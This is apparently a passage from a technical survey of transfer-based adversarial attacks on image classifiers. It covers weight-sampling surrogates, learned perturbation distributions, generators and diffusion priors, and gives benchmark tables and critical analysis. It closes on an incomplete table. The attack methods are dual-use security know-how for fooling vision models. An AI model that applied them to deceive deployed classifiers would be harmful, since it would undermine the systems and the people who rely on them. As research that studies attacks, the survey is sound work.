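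Gubri and colleagues explain the benefit by suggesting that the surrogate and victim are misaligned. LGV's weights lie in flatter regions of the training loss, and adversarial examples crafted on them lie on broader peaks, which should tolerate a small misalignment better. The researchers consider this misalignment most plausible when the two networks have the same or similar architectures.

### Fine-tuning the surrogate to withstand weight noise

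Li and colleagues start from the Gaussian approach and treat $\mathcal{N}(\hat w, \sigma^2 I)$ as an approximate posterior, where $\hat w$ is the trained weights and σ sets the strength of the noise. They use the same variance in every direction because they don't know the distribution of victim models. This is only loosely a posterior, since the data determine its centre but the attacker chooses its width.

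Some noisy networks are worse classifiers than the original, so Li and colleagues fine-tune $\hat w$ to make its whole neighbourhood accurate. Let $F(w)$ be the average loss on the training images. Their starting point is

$$\min_{\hat w}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Delta w\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[F(\hat w+\Delta w)\big]$$

Estimating this average at every training step would take many samples. They replace it with the worst case among weight changes whose probability density exceeds a threshold. For a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, these changes form a ball of some radius λ:

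$$\min_{\hat w}\ \max_{\|\Delta w\|_2\le\lambda}\ F(\hat w+\Delta w)$$

For small changes, $F(\hat w+\Delta w)\approx F(\hat w)+\Delta w^\top\nabla F(\hat w)$. The most harmful change then points straight up the gradient:

$$\Delta w^*=\lambda\,\frac{\nabla F(\hat w)}{\|\nabla F(\hat w)\|_2}$$

Substituting it gives the objective $F(\hat w)+\lambda\|\nabla F(\hat w)\|_2$. Fine-tuning therefore lowers the training loss and penalises steep slopes around the weights, much as PGN penalises them around the image.

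The gradient of this objective is $\nabla F(\hat w)+H\Delta w^*$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $F$. As in PGN, a second gradient taken a short distance away is enough to estimate the Hessian term. With a small constant γ, the training gradient is

$$\nabla F(\hat w)+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big[\nabla F(\hat w+\gamma\Delta w^*)-\nabla F(\hat w)\Big]$$

The worst-case objective is more loosely connected to the original average than the derivation suggests. For fine-tuning with plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues set the ball's radius λ to 2, and they attack with σ = 0.009. Their ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a typical draw lies about $0.009\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 30$ from the centre, far outside the ball. Fine-tuning therefore protects against a change much shorter than a typical draw, but one that, to first order, raises the loss over 200 times as much as a typical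 draw changes it.

Fine-tuning makes the sampled networks more accurate. At σ = 0.009, the worst of 100 samples classified 90.59% of test images correctly before fine-tuning and 91.91% after. The accuracy of the network at the centre of the distribution rose from 91.68% to 92.65%.

### Learning the spread with SWAG

Some weights matter more than others, but Gaussian noise of equal strength does not account for this. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) proposed estimating the spread from training itself, using a method called SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). SWAG records the weights at intervals during training and fits a Gaussian, with their average as its centre and a covariance estimated from their variation. For example, a weight that takes the values 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54 has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation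 of about 0.03. A weight that barely moves gets a much narrower distribution.

SWAG also estimates how weights vary together, and Maddox and colleagues report that the resulting distribution approximates the shape of the true posterior. Li and colleagues found that these correlations made little difference to transfer and kept only each weight's variance. Their attack therefore does not seem to need a close match to the posterior's shape.

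They reported these average success rates in 2023, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. The last column comes from their tests on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a budget of 8/255.

| Success rate, % | FGSM, 6 CIFAR-10 victims | I-FGSM, 6 CIFAR-10 victims | I-FGSM, Inception-v3 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 30.5 | 43.1 | 15.6 |
| Gaussian weights | 36.2 | 57.4 | 31.0 |
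| Gaussian weights after fine-tuning | 47.0 | 79.0 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning and SWAG | 50.7 | 83.4 | 73.2 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning improves I-FGSM by 21.6 points and sampling improves it by 14.3. SWAG adds only 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 but 22 on Inception-v3. The learned variances may not account for all of this gain, because the SWAG results also use a much higher learning rate for fine-tuning, 0.05 instead of 0.001. LGV's results suggest that a high learning rate can improve a surrogate by itself.

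### Comparisons with other weight samples

Against ten convolutional ImageNet models, Li and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 91.3%, compared with 72.3% for LGV and 27.7% for I-FGSM. Its lead over LGV was much smaller on CIFAR-10, at 83.4% to 79.2%.

They also compared their attack with an ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception-v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. The ensemble averaged 46.6% on seven ImageNet victims, while the Bayesian attack averaged 92.2% by fine-tuning and sampling around ResNet-50 alone. Adding MobileNet to the Bayesian attack raised its average only to 93.1%.

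At a budget of 4/255, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 80.3% of images against DenseNet-121, compared with 61.5% for Langevin sampling, and on 61.2% against EfficientNet-B0, compared with 31.1%. Li and colleagues copied the Langevin figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the attack, so other differences in the set-up may contribute to the gap.

The result is still surprising because the Langevin experiments had suggested that, on ImageNet, transfer improves mainly by sampling around several separate solutions. SWAG, which samples near one solution, did worse than Langevin sampling in those tests. Li and colleagues also sample near one solution but do better. Their main addition is the fine-tuning objective, so the result is further evidence that a better surrogate can matter more than a wider range of surrogates.

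### Sampling weights and inputs together

In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues sample input noise as well. They reason that victims preprocess images differently, so the same file can reach two networks as slightly different inputs. The attacker draws $M$ sets of weights $w_j$ and $S$ noise images $e_k$, then maximises

$$\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{S}L(x+\delta+e_k,\,y,\,w_j)$$

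where $L$ is the surrogate's loss with the given weights. The formula treats the two kinds of noise as independent. Without fine-tuning, sampling both raised the average success rate by 17.05 points over sampling weights alone. With five samples of each, a step needs 25 gradient evaluations instead of the five needed for five sets of weights, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

Fine-tuning now must protect against changes to both the weights and the images. The worst-case image noise follows the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, just as $\Delta w^*$ follows the gradient with respect to the weights. The surrogate therefore trains on mildly adversarial images, and Li and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to adversarial training.

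They tested the attacks on ten ImageNet victim models, which this time included four transformers and MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolutions nor attention. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Success rate, % | VGG-19 | ViT-B | Swin-B | MLP-Mixer | Average of 10 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 44.5 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Gaussian weights and inputs, no fine-tuning | 82.9 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 27.1 | 45.1 |
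| LGV | 90.8 | 14.2 | 16.5 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuned weights only, with SWAG | 97.1 | 24.0 | 24.8 | 31.0 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned weights and inputs | 99.1 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 61.0 | 75.2 |

Sampling only the weights succeeds on almost every image against VGG-19, but on 18% to 34% of images against the transformers and MLP-Mixer. Adding input noise to both the attack and the fine-tuning at least roughly doubles those lower rates. The table does not separate the effect of averaging over noisy inputs from the effect of using a surrogate that has learned to resist them.

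### The benchmark's ensemble table

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues classify the Bayesian attack, LGV and Ghost Networks as ensemble attacks, along with a plain ensemble that averages several models. At a budget of 16/255, the Bayesian attack has the highest average, at 74.1%. Of the other three, the plain ensemble averages 66.8%, LGV 58.8% and Ghost Networks 43.9%.

These averages include models that some of the attacks optimised against directly. According to the table's caption, every attack used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, and all four are also among the thirteen test models. The plain ensemble's results are consistent with the caption, since it succeeds on at least 99.4% of images on each of the four. But Ghost Networks reaches 99.3% on ResNet-50 and only 51.6% on Inception-v3, so it probably used ResNet-50 alone. LGV probably did too,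 since it reaches 80.6% on Inception-v3. The Bayesian attack's rates of 96.5% to 99.9% on the four models are consistent with using either ResNet-50 alone or all four as surrogates.

Leaving out all four gives a fairer comparison on the remaining nine test models, which are four transformers and five defences. The last two columns are calculated from the benchmark's individual results.

| Success rate, % | Likely surrogates | All 13 models | 9 models outside the surrogate list | 4 transformers |
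|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 38.3 | 27.7 | 22.8 |
| Ghost Networks | ResNet-50 | 43.9 | 30.1 | 24.7 |
| LGV | ResNet-50 | 58.8 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| Plain ensemble | All four | 66.8 | 52.2 | 54.4 |
| Bayesian attack | Unclear | 74.1 | 63.0 | 71.0 |

The order stays the same, but the Bayesian attack's lead over the plain ensemble grows from 7 points to 11, and on transformers it is almost 17. Ghost Networks gains little over MI-FGSM. Its 9.9% on Swin may be an error, since it reaches 41.5% on Visformer, but a more typical figure would not change the ranking.

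Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is suboptimal and that methods which adjust the models' weights or gradients outperform plain ensembles. Their own figures hardly support this. Of the four methods they cite, only AdaEA beats the plain ensemble, averaging 67.1% against 66.8%. SVRE, SMER and CWA average 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%.

Adversarial examples made on one suitable surrogate can transfer better than those the Bayesian attack makes by sampling from a distribution of less suitable ones. In the same benchmark, distribution-relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes one ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training data more closely, then attacks it without sampling any weights. DRA averages 86.4% on all thirteen models and 82.0% on the four transformers.

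### Three sampled surrogates in a bilevel attack

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, September 2026) uses sampled weights to choose where an attack starts. Its method, manifold-anchored bilevel transfer (MABT), is a bilevel optimisation, meaning one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is to attack the ordinary surrogate. The outer problem is to find a starting perturbation from which that attack will also work on other models.

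The attacker fine-tunes the surrogate using Li and colleagues' method, then adds Gaussian noise to its weights three times to create three fixed variants that represent other models. In each of three preparatory rounds, the attacker takes an inner attack step and adjusts the starting perturbation to raise the average loss on the variants. A normal ten-step attack follows. Before computing a gradient, the inner attack also shrinks each image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again, which removes some fine detail.

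Averaged over 16 combinations of attacks, MABT raised the success rate on twelve victims from 22.5% to 39.3%. A separate test with PGD, the iterative attack from a random start, shows what each component adds:

| Average success rate with PGD, % | Without resizing | With resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 15.2 | 20.2 |
| Start learned with the three variants | 20.0 | 28.6 |

The learned start and the resizing help about equally, and their combined gain is larger than the sum of their separate gains. The learned start requires 18 gradient evaluations in addition to PGD's ten. Without a comparison that uses those extra evaluations on the ordinary surrogate, it is hard to tell how much the variants themselves contribute.

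The paper also contains a much weaker result for the Bayesian attack. Combining it with PGD raised the success rate on a DenseNet from 37.5% to only 49.2%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 98.0% for a DenseNet with the same surrogate architecture and nearly the same budget. Liu and colleagues used ten steps rather than the earlier paper's 50, which may explain part of the gap. Gains from weight sampling evidently depend heavily on the attack's setup.

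### Can one architecture represent another?

Sampling from a posterior over ResNet-50's weights cannot produce a ViT, so the original argument for averaging does not cover a ViT victim. The attacker has no theoretical reason to expect the posterior average to be the best objective in that case. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and describe their Gaussian as a local approximation around the surrogate, not the distribution of unknown victims.

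*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* extends the argument by treating the architecture $a$ as another unknown. The attacker starts with a prior $p(a)$ and updates it:

$$p(a\mid D)\propto p(D\mid a)\,p(a)$$

The attack then averages over architectures, and over weights within each one. $p(D\mid a)$ is the probability that an architecture assigns to the training data after averaging over its weights. It is hard to compute, so the experiments rely on the assumption that it is about equal for all candidate architectures.

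The researchers tested the extension by using each of five architectures in turn as the victim and the other four as surrogates. On ImageNet, sampling several sets of weights per architecture instead of using one network each raised the success rate from 61.0% to 90.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 49.7% to 79.4% on EfficientNet-B0. The posterior never contained the victim, so the success shows that different architectures share weaknesses. All five were convolutional networks, which makes shared weaknesses more likely.

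The researchers suggest that variation in one architecture's weights might be informative about variation in another's. The results on transformers support a weak version of this idea, because sampling weights around ResNet-50 roughly triples I-FGSM's success on ViT-B and Swin-B, but most attacks still fail. Monte Carlo error alone cannot explain the remaining gap, since every sampled model would be a ResNet-50, however many were drawn.

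Unlike work that samples from a Gaussian around one ResNet-50, *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses its distribution by measuring transfer between architectures. It starts with four transformers and makes three randomised variants of each by dropping attention heads, rescaling attention scores or mixing internal features. To set the amount of randomness, it crafts examples on one variant and measures how often they fool the other three original transformers. It searches for the best setting with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose efficiently what to try next. This does not make the variants posterior samples. The full attack, which also reweights the models and takes larger steps, beat the best earlier method by an average of 15.3 points against convolutional victims.

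## Can an attack learn a distribution of perturbations?

An attacker who samples images or weights still ends up with one perturbation per image. Some attacks put the distribution on the perturbation δ itself, so that the attacker can draw as many perturbations as needed. The obvious way to learn such a distribution Π is to maximise the expected loss within the budget:

$$\max_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\Pi}\big[F(\delta)\big]$$

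Here $F(\delta)$ is the surrogate's loss on the altered image, averaged over transformed copies.

This objective does not produce a useful distribution by itself. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the best Π puts all its probability on the single perturbation with the highest loss. Any spread has to come from something else, such as noise in the optimisation or an explicit reward for variety.

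### A Gaussian from the path of an attack

*Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning*, by Fang, Wang and colleagues, presents ANDA, an attack that applies the idea behind SWAG to perturbations instead of weights. Near a good solution, noisy training keeps moving instead of converging, and under certain conditions the weights it visits approximate a Gaussian posterior. I-FGSM has no noise, so ANDA adds some by randomly shifting the image.

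At each step the attacker computes gradients for $n$ shifted copies and updates $\bar g$, the mean of all gradients so far. The difference between each new gradient and $\bar g$ becomes a column of a matrix $D$. The image then moves by a small step α along the sign of $\bar g$. After $T$ steps, the attacker has a Gaussian with mean $\bar g$ and covariance

$$\Sigma = \frac{DD^{\top}}{nT-1}$$

For a 299 by 299 colour image, this covariance has about 72 billion entries, but the attacker never needs to write it out. A draw is simply

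$$\bar g + \frac{Dz}{\sqrt{nT-1}}$$

where $z$ is a list of $nT$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each draw is therefore the mean plus a random mixture of the stored deviations. With 20 copies and ten steps, draws can vary in at most 200 directions, in a space with 268,203 dimensions.

Suppose four copies give one pixel gradients of +5, +3, +4 and +4, and another pixel +5, −4, +3 and −2. The first pixel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so practically every draw is positive. The second has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.2, so about 55% of draws raise the pixel and the rest lower it. Samples differ mainly at pixels like the second, where the gradient's sign varies between copies.

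MultiANDA repeats the process from several random starting points near the image. Each run produces a Gaussian, and together the Gaussians form a mixture that can have several peaks. The attacker averages the means of the runs to make a single adversarial example, or samples from each Gaussian to make many.

Fang and colleagues plotted the gradients of 300 steps in two dimensions for three images, and took the rounded clouds they saw as evidence that the distribution is Gaussian. This evidence is weak because they made the plots with t-SNE, which preserves which points are neighbours much better than it preserves the shape of a cloud. The theory also assumes that the optimisation is already close to a peak of the loss. They argue that ten steps are enough to get that close, partly because even the one-step FGSM is a strong attack.

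### Testing the samples

Most of Fang and colleagues' results concern the single image that ANDA reaches after its last step, which does not depend on the covariance. Because the mean of the gradients has the same sign as their sum, this version of ANDA is MI-FGSM with μ = 1 and several shifted copies per step, except that it does not rescale each step's gradient. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled all six other undefended models on 840 of 1,000 images. MultiANDA did so on 863 and variance tuning on 517.

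In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ANDA has an average success rate of 62.4%, or 59.3% when the surrogate is excluded, which puts it between variance tuning and PGN. The comparison with TIM is more informative, because ANDA computes a gradient for every shifted copy instead of blurring a single gradient as TIM does. ANDA's lead of more than 23 points over TIM fits the earlier objection to blurring, although ANDA also uses more gradients per step.

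Fang and colleagues tested the distribution itself by drawing 20 perturbations for each image. The samples had success rates close to those of the single image, even on defended models, and the team concluded that they had approximated the distribution well.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds. What the attacker samples is a gradient, not a whole perturbation, and it replaces only the last step:

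$$x^{adv}_m = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\big\{x_{T-1} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_m)\big\}$$

where $g_m$ is the $m$-th draw. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, all samples share the first nine steps and no pixel differs by more than 3.2/255 between any two of them. They would probably transfer about equally well even if the Gaussian were a poor fit. A useful control would be to replace the last step with random signs. If those images did as well as the samples, the learned covariance would have contributed nothing.

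### A generator that rewards variety

An older method, *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017), samples the entire perturbation. It trains a neural network, called a generator, to turn ten random numbers into a perturbation. Each perturbation is universal, meaning that it should work when added to almost any image. The generator's last layer keeps every pixel change within 10/255.

Their design adapts generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. There were no "real" perturbations to learn from, so Mopuri and colleagues replaced the second network with the classifier under attack and kept its weights fixed. One part of the training loss falls as the classifier gives less probability to its original prediction. The other part falls as the classifier's predictions for the same image under two different perturbations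 move further apart. Without this second part, the generator could produce the same perturbation every time.

Perturbations from a generator trained against VGG-19 changed VGG-19's predicted label on 83.8% of images and ResNet-152's on 65.4%. These figures are averages over many sampled perturbations, and the rates varied little between samples, with standard deviations of about two percentage points. Over all pairs of networks, the average was 65.7%, compared with 57.7% for an earlier method that finds one universal perturbation at a time.

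Mopuri and colleagues measured the drawback of variety by changing the weight on the second part of the loss for ResNet-50. They counted how many labels made up 95% of the classifier's predictions on the altered images.

| Weight on variety | Images with a changed label, % | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0 | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3 | 348 |

They also picked two random inputs to the generator, moved from one to the other in small steps and tested the perturbation at each step. The pattern changed gradually, as it would with any continuous generator, but it also fooled the classifier at every step. These perturbations therefore appear to belong to connected regions of errors rather than being isolated points.

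We cannot tell from the generator how large those regions are. It takes ten input numbers, so its outputs lie on a surface of at most ten dimensions, and it may miss whole families of perturbations. Its probabilities also have no clear meaning, because Mopuri and colleagues define their target as the set of all perturbations that fool the classifier, and a set does not determine which of its members should be more likely.

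### Generators that take an image as input

Later generators take an image as input and return an altered version. CDTP, from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), trains a generator against a fixed surrogate and clips its output to the budget. The generator has no random input, so it gives the attacker one adversarial example per image rather than a distribution to sample from. The averaging happens during training, which maximises the expected loss over a large collection of images.

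CDTP's loss compares the surrogate's raw scores before and after the change. If $a_k$ is the score for label $k$ on the clean image and $a'_k$ the score on the altered one, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

Suppose that, with two labels, the alteration lowers the true label's score from 9 to 4 and raises the other's from 1 to 3. The ordinary cross-entropy loss depends only on the final scores, 4 and 3, and its derivative with respect to the true label's score has size 0.27. The new loss depends on the changes, −5 and +2, and its derivative has size 0.999, so the generator gets a stronger training signal. The new loss raised the success rate by about seven to nine percentage points on four networks, for example from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

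The training pictures do not have to resemble the victim's images. A generator trained on paintings against Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 on 99.7% of photographs, while the best per-image attack in the comparison reached 75.2%. That comparison is from 2019, but the newer per-image attacks described earlier also score below 99.7% on this pair. Transfer depends strongly on the surrogate. At a budget of 10/255, a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 87.0% of images, but one trained against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on only 47.9%.

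*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, by Nakka and Salzmann, presents LTP, which trains a generator to maximise the squared distance between the clean and altered images' features at a middle layer of the surrogate, without using the surrogate's predictions. Nakka and Salzmann chose middle layers because different architectures seem to learn similar features there. The layers they used typically scored above 0.75 on a standard similarity measure with a maximum of 1.

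A generator can produce a large distance while disrupting few features. *NAT* (2025) found that LTP's generator mostly disrupts a few neurons that respond to closely related concepts. The paper therefore trains generators to target individual neurons.

### What the attacker reuses and what is lost

Once a distribution or generator exists, producing a new perturbation takes little computation. ANDA mixes stored gradients, and a generator needs one forward pass. Training a generator takes a lot of computation, so it is worthwhile only for many images.

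A generator uses the same weights for every image, so it cannot tailor each perturbation as closely as a separate optimisation can. This disadvantage is clearest in NAG, whose perturbations do not depend on the image at all. Its generator for ResNet-152 changes that model's label on 87.2% of images, whereas iterative per-image attacks on the same model almost always succeed.

The same restriction may help on other networks. A quirk of the surrogate at one image has little influence on an average over thousands of images, so the generator is less likely to overfit to it. Mopuri and colleagues found that increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images raised average success on three other networks from 39.5% to 67.5%. Success on the surrogate also rose, from 61.5% to 91.2%, so a better generator may explain much of the gain.

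A generator trained against four networks fooled three unseen networks on an average of 76.4% of images, compared with 60% to 71% for generators trained against one of the four.

The benchmark includes both image-based generators. It also includes DiffAttack, which uses a pretrained image generator but optimises each image separately.

| Success rate, % | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of all 13 models |
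|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDA | 99.9 | 84.5 | 72.4 | 41.4 | 66.8 | 62.4 |
| CDTP | 97.1 | 99.2 | 95.9 | 38.3 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| LTP | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 53.5 | 94.1 | 75.1 |
| DiffAttack | 92.3 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 30.7 | 47.1 | 48.2 |

LTP comes close to MEF's 77.5%, but the attacks may not have used the same surrogate. Wang and colleagues normally use ResNet-50, and DiffAttack's results are consistent with that surrogate. CDTP and LTP do best on VGG-16, so their generators were probably trained against a different one. Wang and colleagues also warn that comparing attacks of different types can be misleading.

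### Norm bounds as priors

DiffAttack and similar attacks use a generative model to decide which altered images are plausible. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, give a Bayesian argument for doing so. They start with a targeted attack, which looks for a perturbation no larger than ε that gives the chosen label $y'$ the highest probability. They then replace the limit with a penalty on size:

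$$\min_\delta\ -\log p(y'\mid x+\delta) + \lambda\|\delta\| \;=\; \min_\delta\ -\log\Big[p(y'\mid x+\delta)\,e^{-\lambda\|\delta\|}\Big]$$

The factor $e^{-\lambda\|\delta\|}$ acts as a prior that favours small perturbations. It works in the usual direction, unlike BayAtk's literal prior on the image, because a targeted attacker wants the product to be high. Xue and colleagues point out that this prior depends only on the size of the perturbation, not on the content of the image.

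Unlike a penalty, a hard bound corresponds to a uniform prior, which gives the same density to all perturbations inside the budget and zero density to those outside it. The invented example below compares a bound of 16/255 with a penalty of λ = 0.1 for each 1/255 of the largest pixel change.

| | Largest change | Probability of the chosen label | Score with the hard bound | Score with the penalty |
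|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 4/255 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Perturbation B | 12/255 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Perturbation C | 20/255 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.12 |

The hard bound selects B and rules out C. The penalty selects A but would allow C if nothing better were available. Some value of λ may produce the same perturbation as a given bound, although for a nonlinear network there may be no such value. Any matching value would depend on the image and the surrogate, so the attacker could not fix it in advance as a prior.

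The objection by Xue and colleagues applies to both priors, because each makes changes of equal size equally probable, whether they follow the edges of a leaf or scatter noise across a clear sky. Xue and colleagues infer that an ordinary attack transfers only if the surrogate and victim share adversarial features, and propose a generative prior as the remedy.

However, an attacker can also improve transfer by changing the other factor, $p(y'\mid x+\delta)$, or its untargeted equivalent, as averaging over transformed copies does. OPS averages 91.2% in the benchmark with an ordinary hard bound, so a prior that ignores content does not by itself prevent strong transfer.

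### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones by starting from noise. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffAttack, which uses Stable Diffusion, a model that works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. DiffAttack runs the last part of the denoising process backwards to get a noisy latent for the original photograph. It then adjusts this latent until the denoised image fools the surrogate.

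The loss has two further terms. One spreads the diffusion model's attention evenly over the image, so that the model no longer links the object's name to its pixels. Chen and colleagues hope that an image that confuses the diffusion model this way will also confuse other models. The other term keeps the image's layout close to the original. DiffAttack sets no limit on how much the pixels can change. Starting from a noisier latent leaves more room for the attack but distorts the image more.

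Xue and colleagues see a mismatch in this approach, because the diffusion model is trained to generate natural photographs and an adversarial image also needs features that mislead classifiers. Their attack, TRAIL, therefore retrains part of the diffusion model for 100 iterations on each image. The training loss combines the surrogate's response with the distance between the generated image and the original. The attacker then adds a little noise to the photograph and removes it with the retrained model, guided by the surrogate's gradient.

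This procedure departs from the argument for a generative prior. The prior was supposed to reduce dependence on the surrogate, but retraining fits the diffusion model to the surrogate. TRAIL also never computes how probable an image is under the diffusion model. The term that keeps the image close to the original measures pixel distance, so it is another size penalty that ignores content. The diffusion model's original weights and the way it builds images still influence the result, but the model does not supply the factor $p(x+\delta)$ used in the derivation.

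With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TRAIL averages 75.1% on seven victims and DiffAttack averages 67.3%. This lead is hard to interpret because DiffAttack's results differ by more than that between papers. Xue and colleagues report 70.6% for DiffAttack on Inception-v3, while the benchmark gives 47.1% for the same surrogate and victim. The Inception-v3 that Xue and colleagues used already misclassifies 19.9% of the unaltered photographs, which may explain part of the difference. They also compare TRAIL only with other attacks that have no pixel budget.

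### The Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a simpler method. It uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without the denoising. The autoencoder compresses images into latents and decodes them again. The attacker encodes the photograph as a latent $z_0$, then adjusts the latent over 150 steps to raise the surrogate's loss on the decoded image. Each step averages over four randomly resized and cropped copies. Every ten steps, the attacker also blurs the difference between the current latent and $z_0$, which removes small artefacts.

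The pixel budget is 16/255, but the attack enforces it only through a penalty:

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ |x^{adv}_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of colour values. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows with the excess outside it. Read as a prior, it is flat within the budget like a hard bound, but falls off gradually beyond it instead of dropping to zero. Shaar and colleagues avoid clipping because the clipped image might not correspond to any latent.

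With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeds on an average of 86.5% of images against four transformers, 13.7 points more than the best of the seven attacks it was compared with. On ViT it succeeds on 71.3%, compared with 49.5% for the next best attack. It compares less well with other attacks on convolutional networks, reaching 92.8% on VGG-16, where the best earlier attack reaches 98.2%. Shaar and colleagues attribute the gains on transformers to smooth, low-frequency changes that follow the structure of the image.

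Larger changes to the images may be another reason. The adversarial images have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels, or a typical pixel change of about 20/255. An image that stays within the nominal budget of 16/255 at every pixel can't have a ratio below 24 decibels, so the attack must exceed that budget on many images. Encoding and decoding the photograph without any attack already changes a typical pixel by about 13/255.

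The changes are also easy to see, so a natural-image decoder evidently does not guarantee that a strong attack looks natural. Eight people looked at single images and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images, 19.0% of the Latent Transfer Attack's, and 11.5% and 19.2% for the study's two ordinary pixel attacks.

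The ablation shows the same trade-off between success and image quality. Adjusting the latent alone gives an average success rate of 96.8%, but the images look poor. Blurring the latent improves the images but lowers success to 82.0%. Averaging over resized copies then raises success to 90.3%.

The generative model also does not give the best known transfer to transformers. In the benchmark, OPS averages 94.8% on the same four types of transformer, with the same surrogate and a hard budget. Shaar and colleagues did not test OPS, but the comparison should be fair because their results for ANDA and DiffAttack on these transformers are within about two points of the benchmark's.

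## When does the choice of distribution help or hurt transfer?

Most comparisons between attacks change the number of samples, the loss or the surrogate along with the distribution. In the few experiments that change only the distribution, the same transformation can help on one surrogate and hurt on another.

### How wide should the distribution be?

A distribution of intermediate width should work best, because samples that barely differ add little to the average and samples that no longer show the object skew it.

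BayAtk dims one random square of a grid in each copy of the input. Fan and colleagues varied only the number of squares in the grid, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and found that transfer changed little near the best setting.

| Grid | Share of the image in one square, % | Success on Inception-v4, % | Success on ResNet-50, % | Success on ResNet-101, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 2.0 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 87.7 |
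| 14 by 14 | 0.5 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 89.7 |
| 28 by 28 | 0.13 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.5 |
| 56 by 56 | 0.03 | 94.6 | 92.9 | 86.3 |

They suggest that small squares make the attack resemble pixel removal, while large ones delete too many features. Even the largest squares probably do not delete too much, since each covers 2% of the image. The area of a square varies 64-fold in this test, but the success rate never varies by more than 3.4 points. With 1,000 images, a rate near 96% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The drop at 56 by 56 is therefore probably real, but the difference between 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 on Inception-v4 could be chance.

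The width matters more for noise in the surrogate's weights. Li and colleagues varied the standard deviation σ of this noise on CIFAR-10. Without fine-tuning, success peaked at σ = 0.012, where it was 5.7 points higher than the ordinary attack (σ = 0) for FGSM and 14.3 points higher for I-FGSM. When they used SWAG to learn each weight's spread, they added noise of only 0.002 on top. Fine-tuning has its own width, the radius of the weight changes that the surrogate is trained to withstand. On ImageNet, raising this radius from zero improved transfer at first, but success fell sharply once the radius became too large.

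Even a narrow range of transformations can change the network's input substantially. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) varied how far an attacker randomly shrinks CIFAR-10 images before padding them back to full size. For four standard surrogates, a limit of 5% or 10% lowered average attack success by less than a point, and a limit of 40% lowered it by 6.9 points. But a limit of 3% lowered it by 3.9 points, even though it allows the least shrinking. The images are 32 pixels wide, so this limit allows at most two sizes. Shrinking an image by even one pixel recalculates most of its pixel values, so the 3% limit distorts the attacker's gradient while adding almost no variety.

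### When random resizing backfires

Jiang and Chen's main experiment compares standard surrogates with adversarially trained ones, which resist small perturbations because they were trained on adversarial examples. Every attack uses MI-FGSM with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. At each step, the attacker applies DIM-style resizing with probability $p$, which here shrinks the image by up to 10% and pads it.

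The three ImageNet surrogates are ResNet-50s. One had standard training, and the other two were trained on adversarial examples with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The victims, which all had standard training, are Inception-v3, ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. The table gives success rates over the four victims, counting only images that the victim originally classified correctly.

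| Success rate, % | $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
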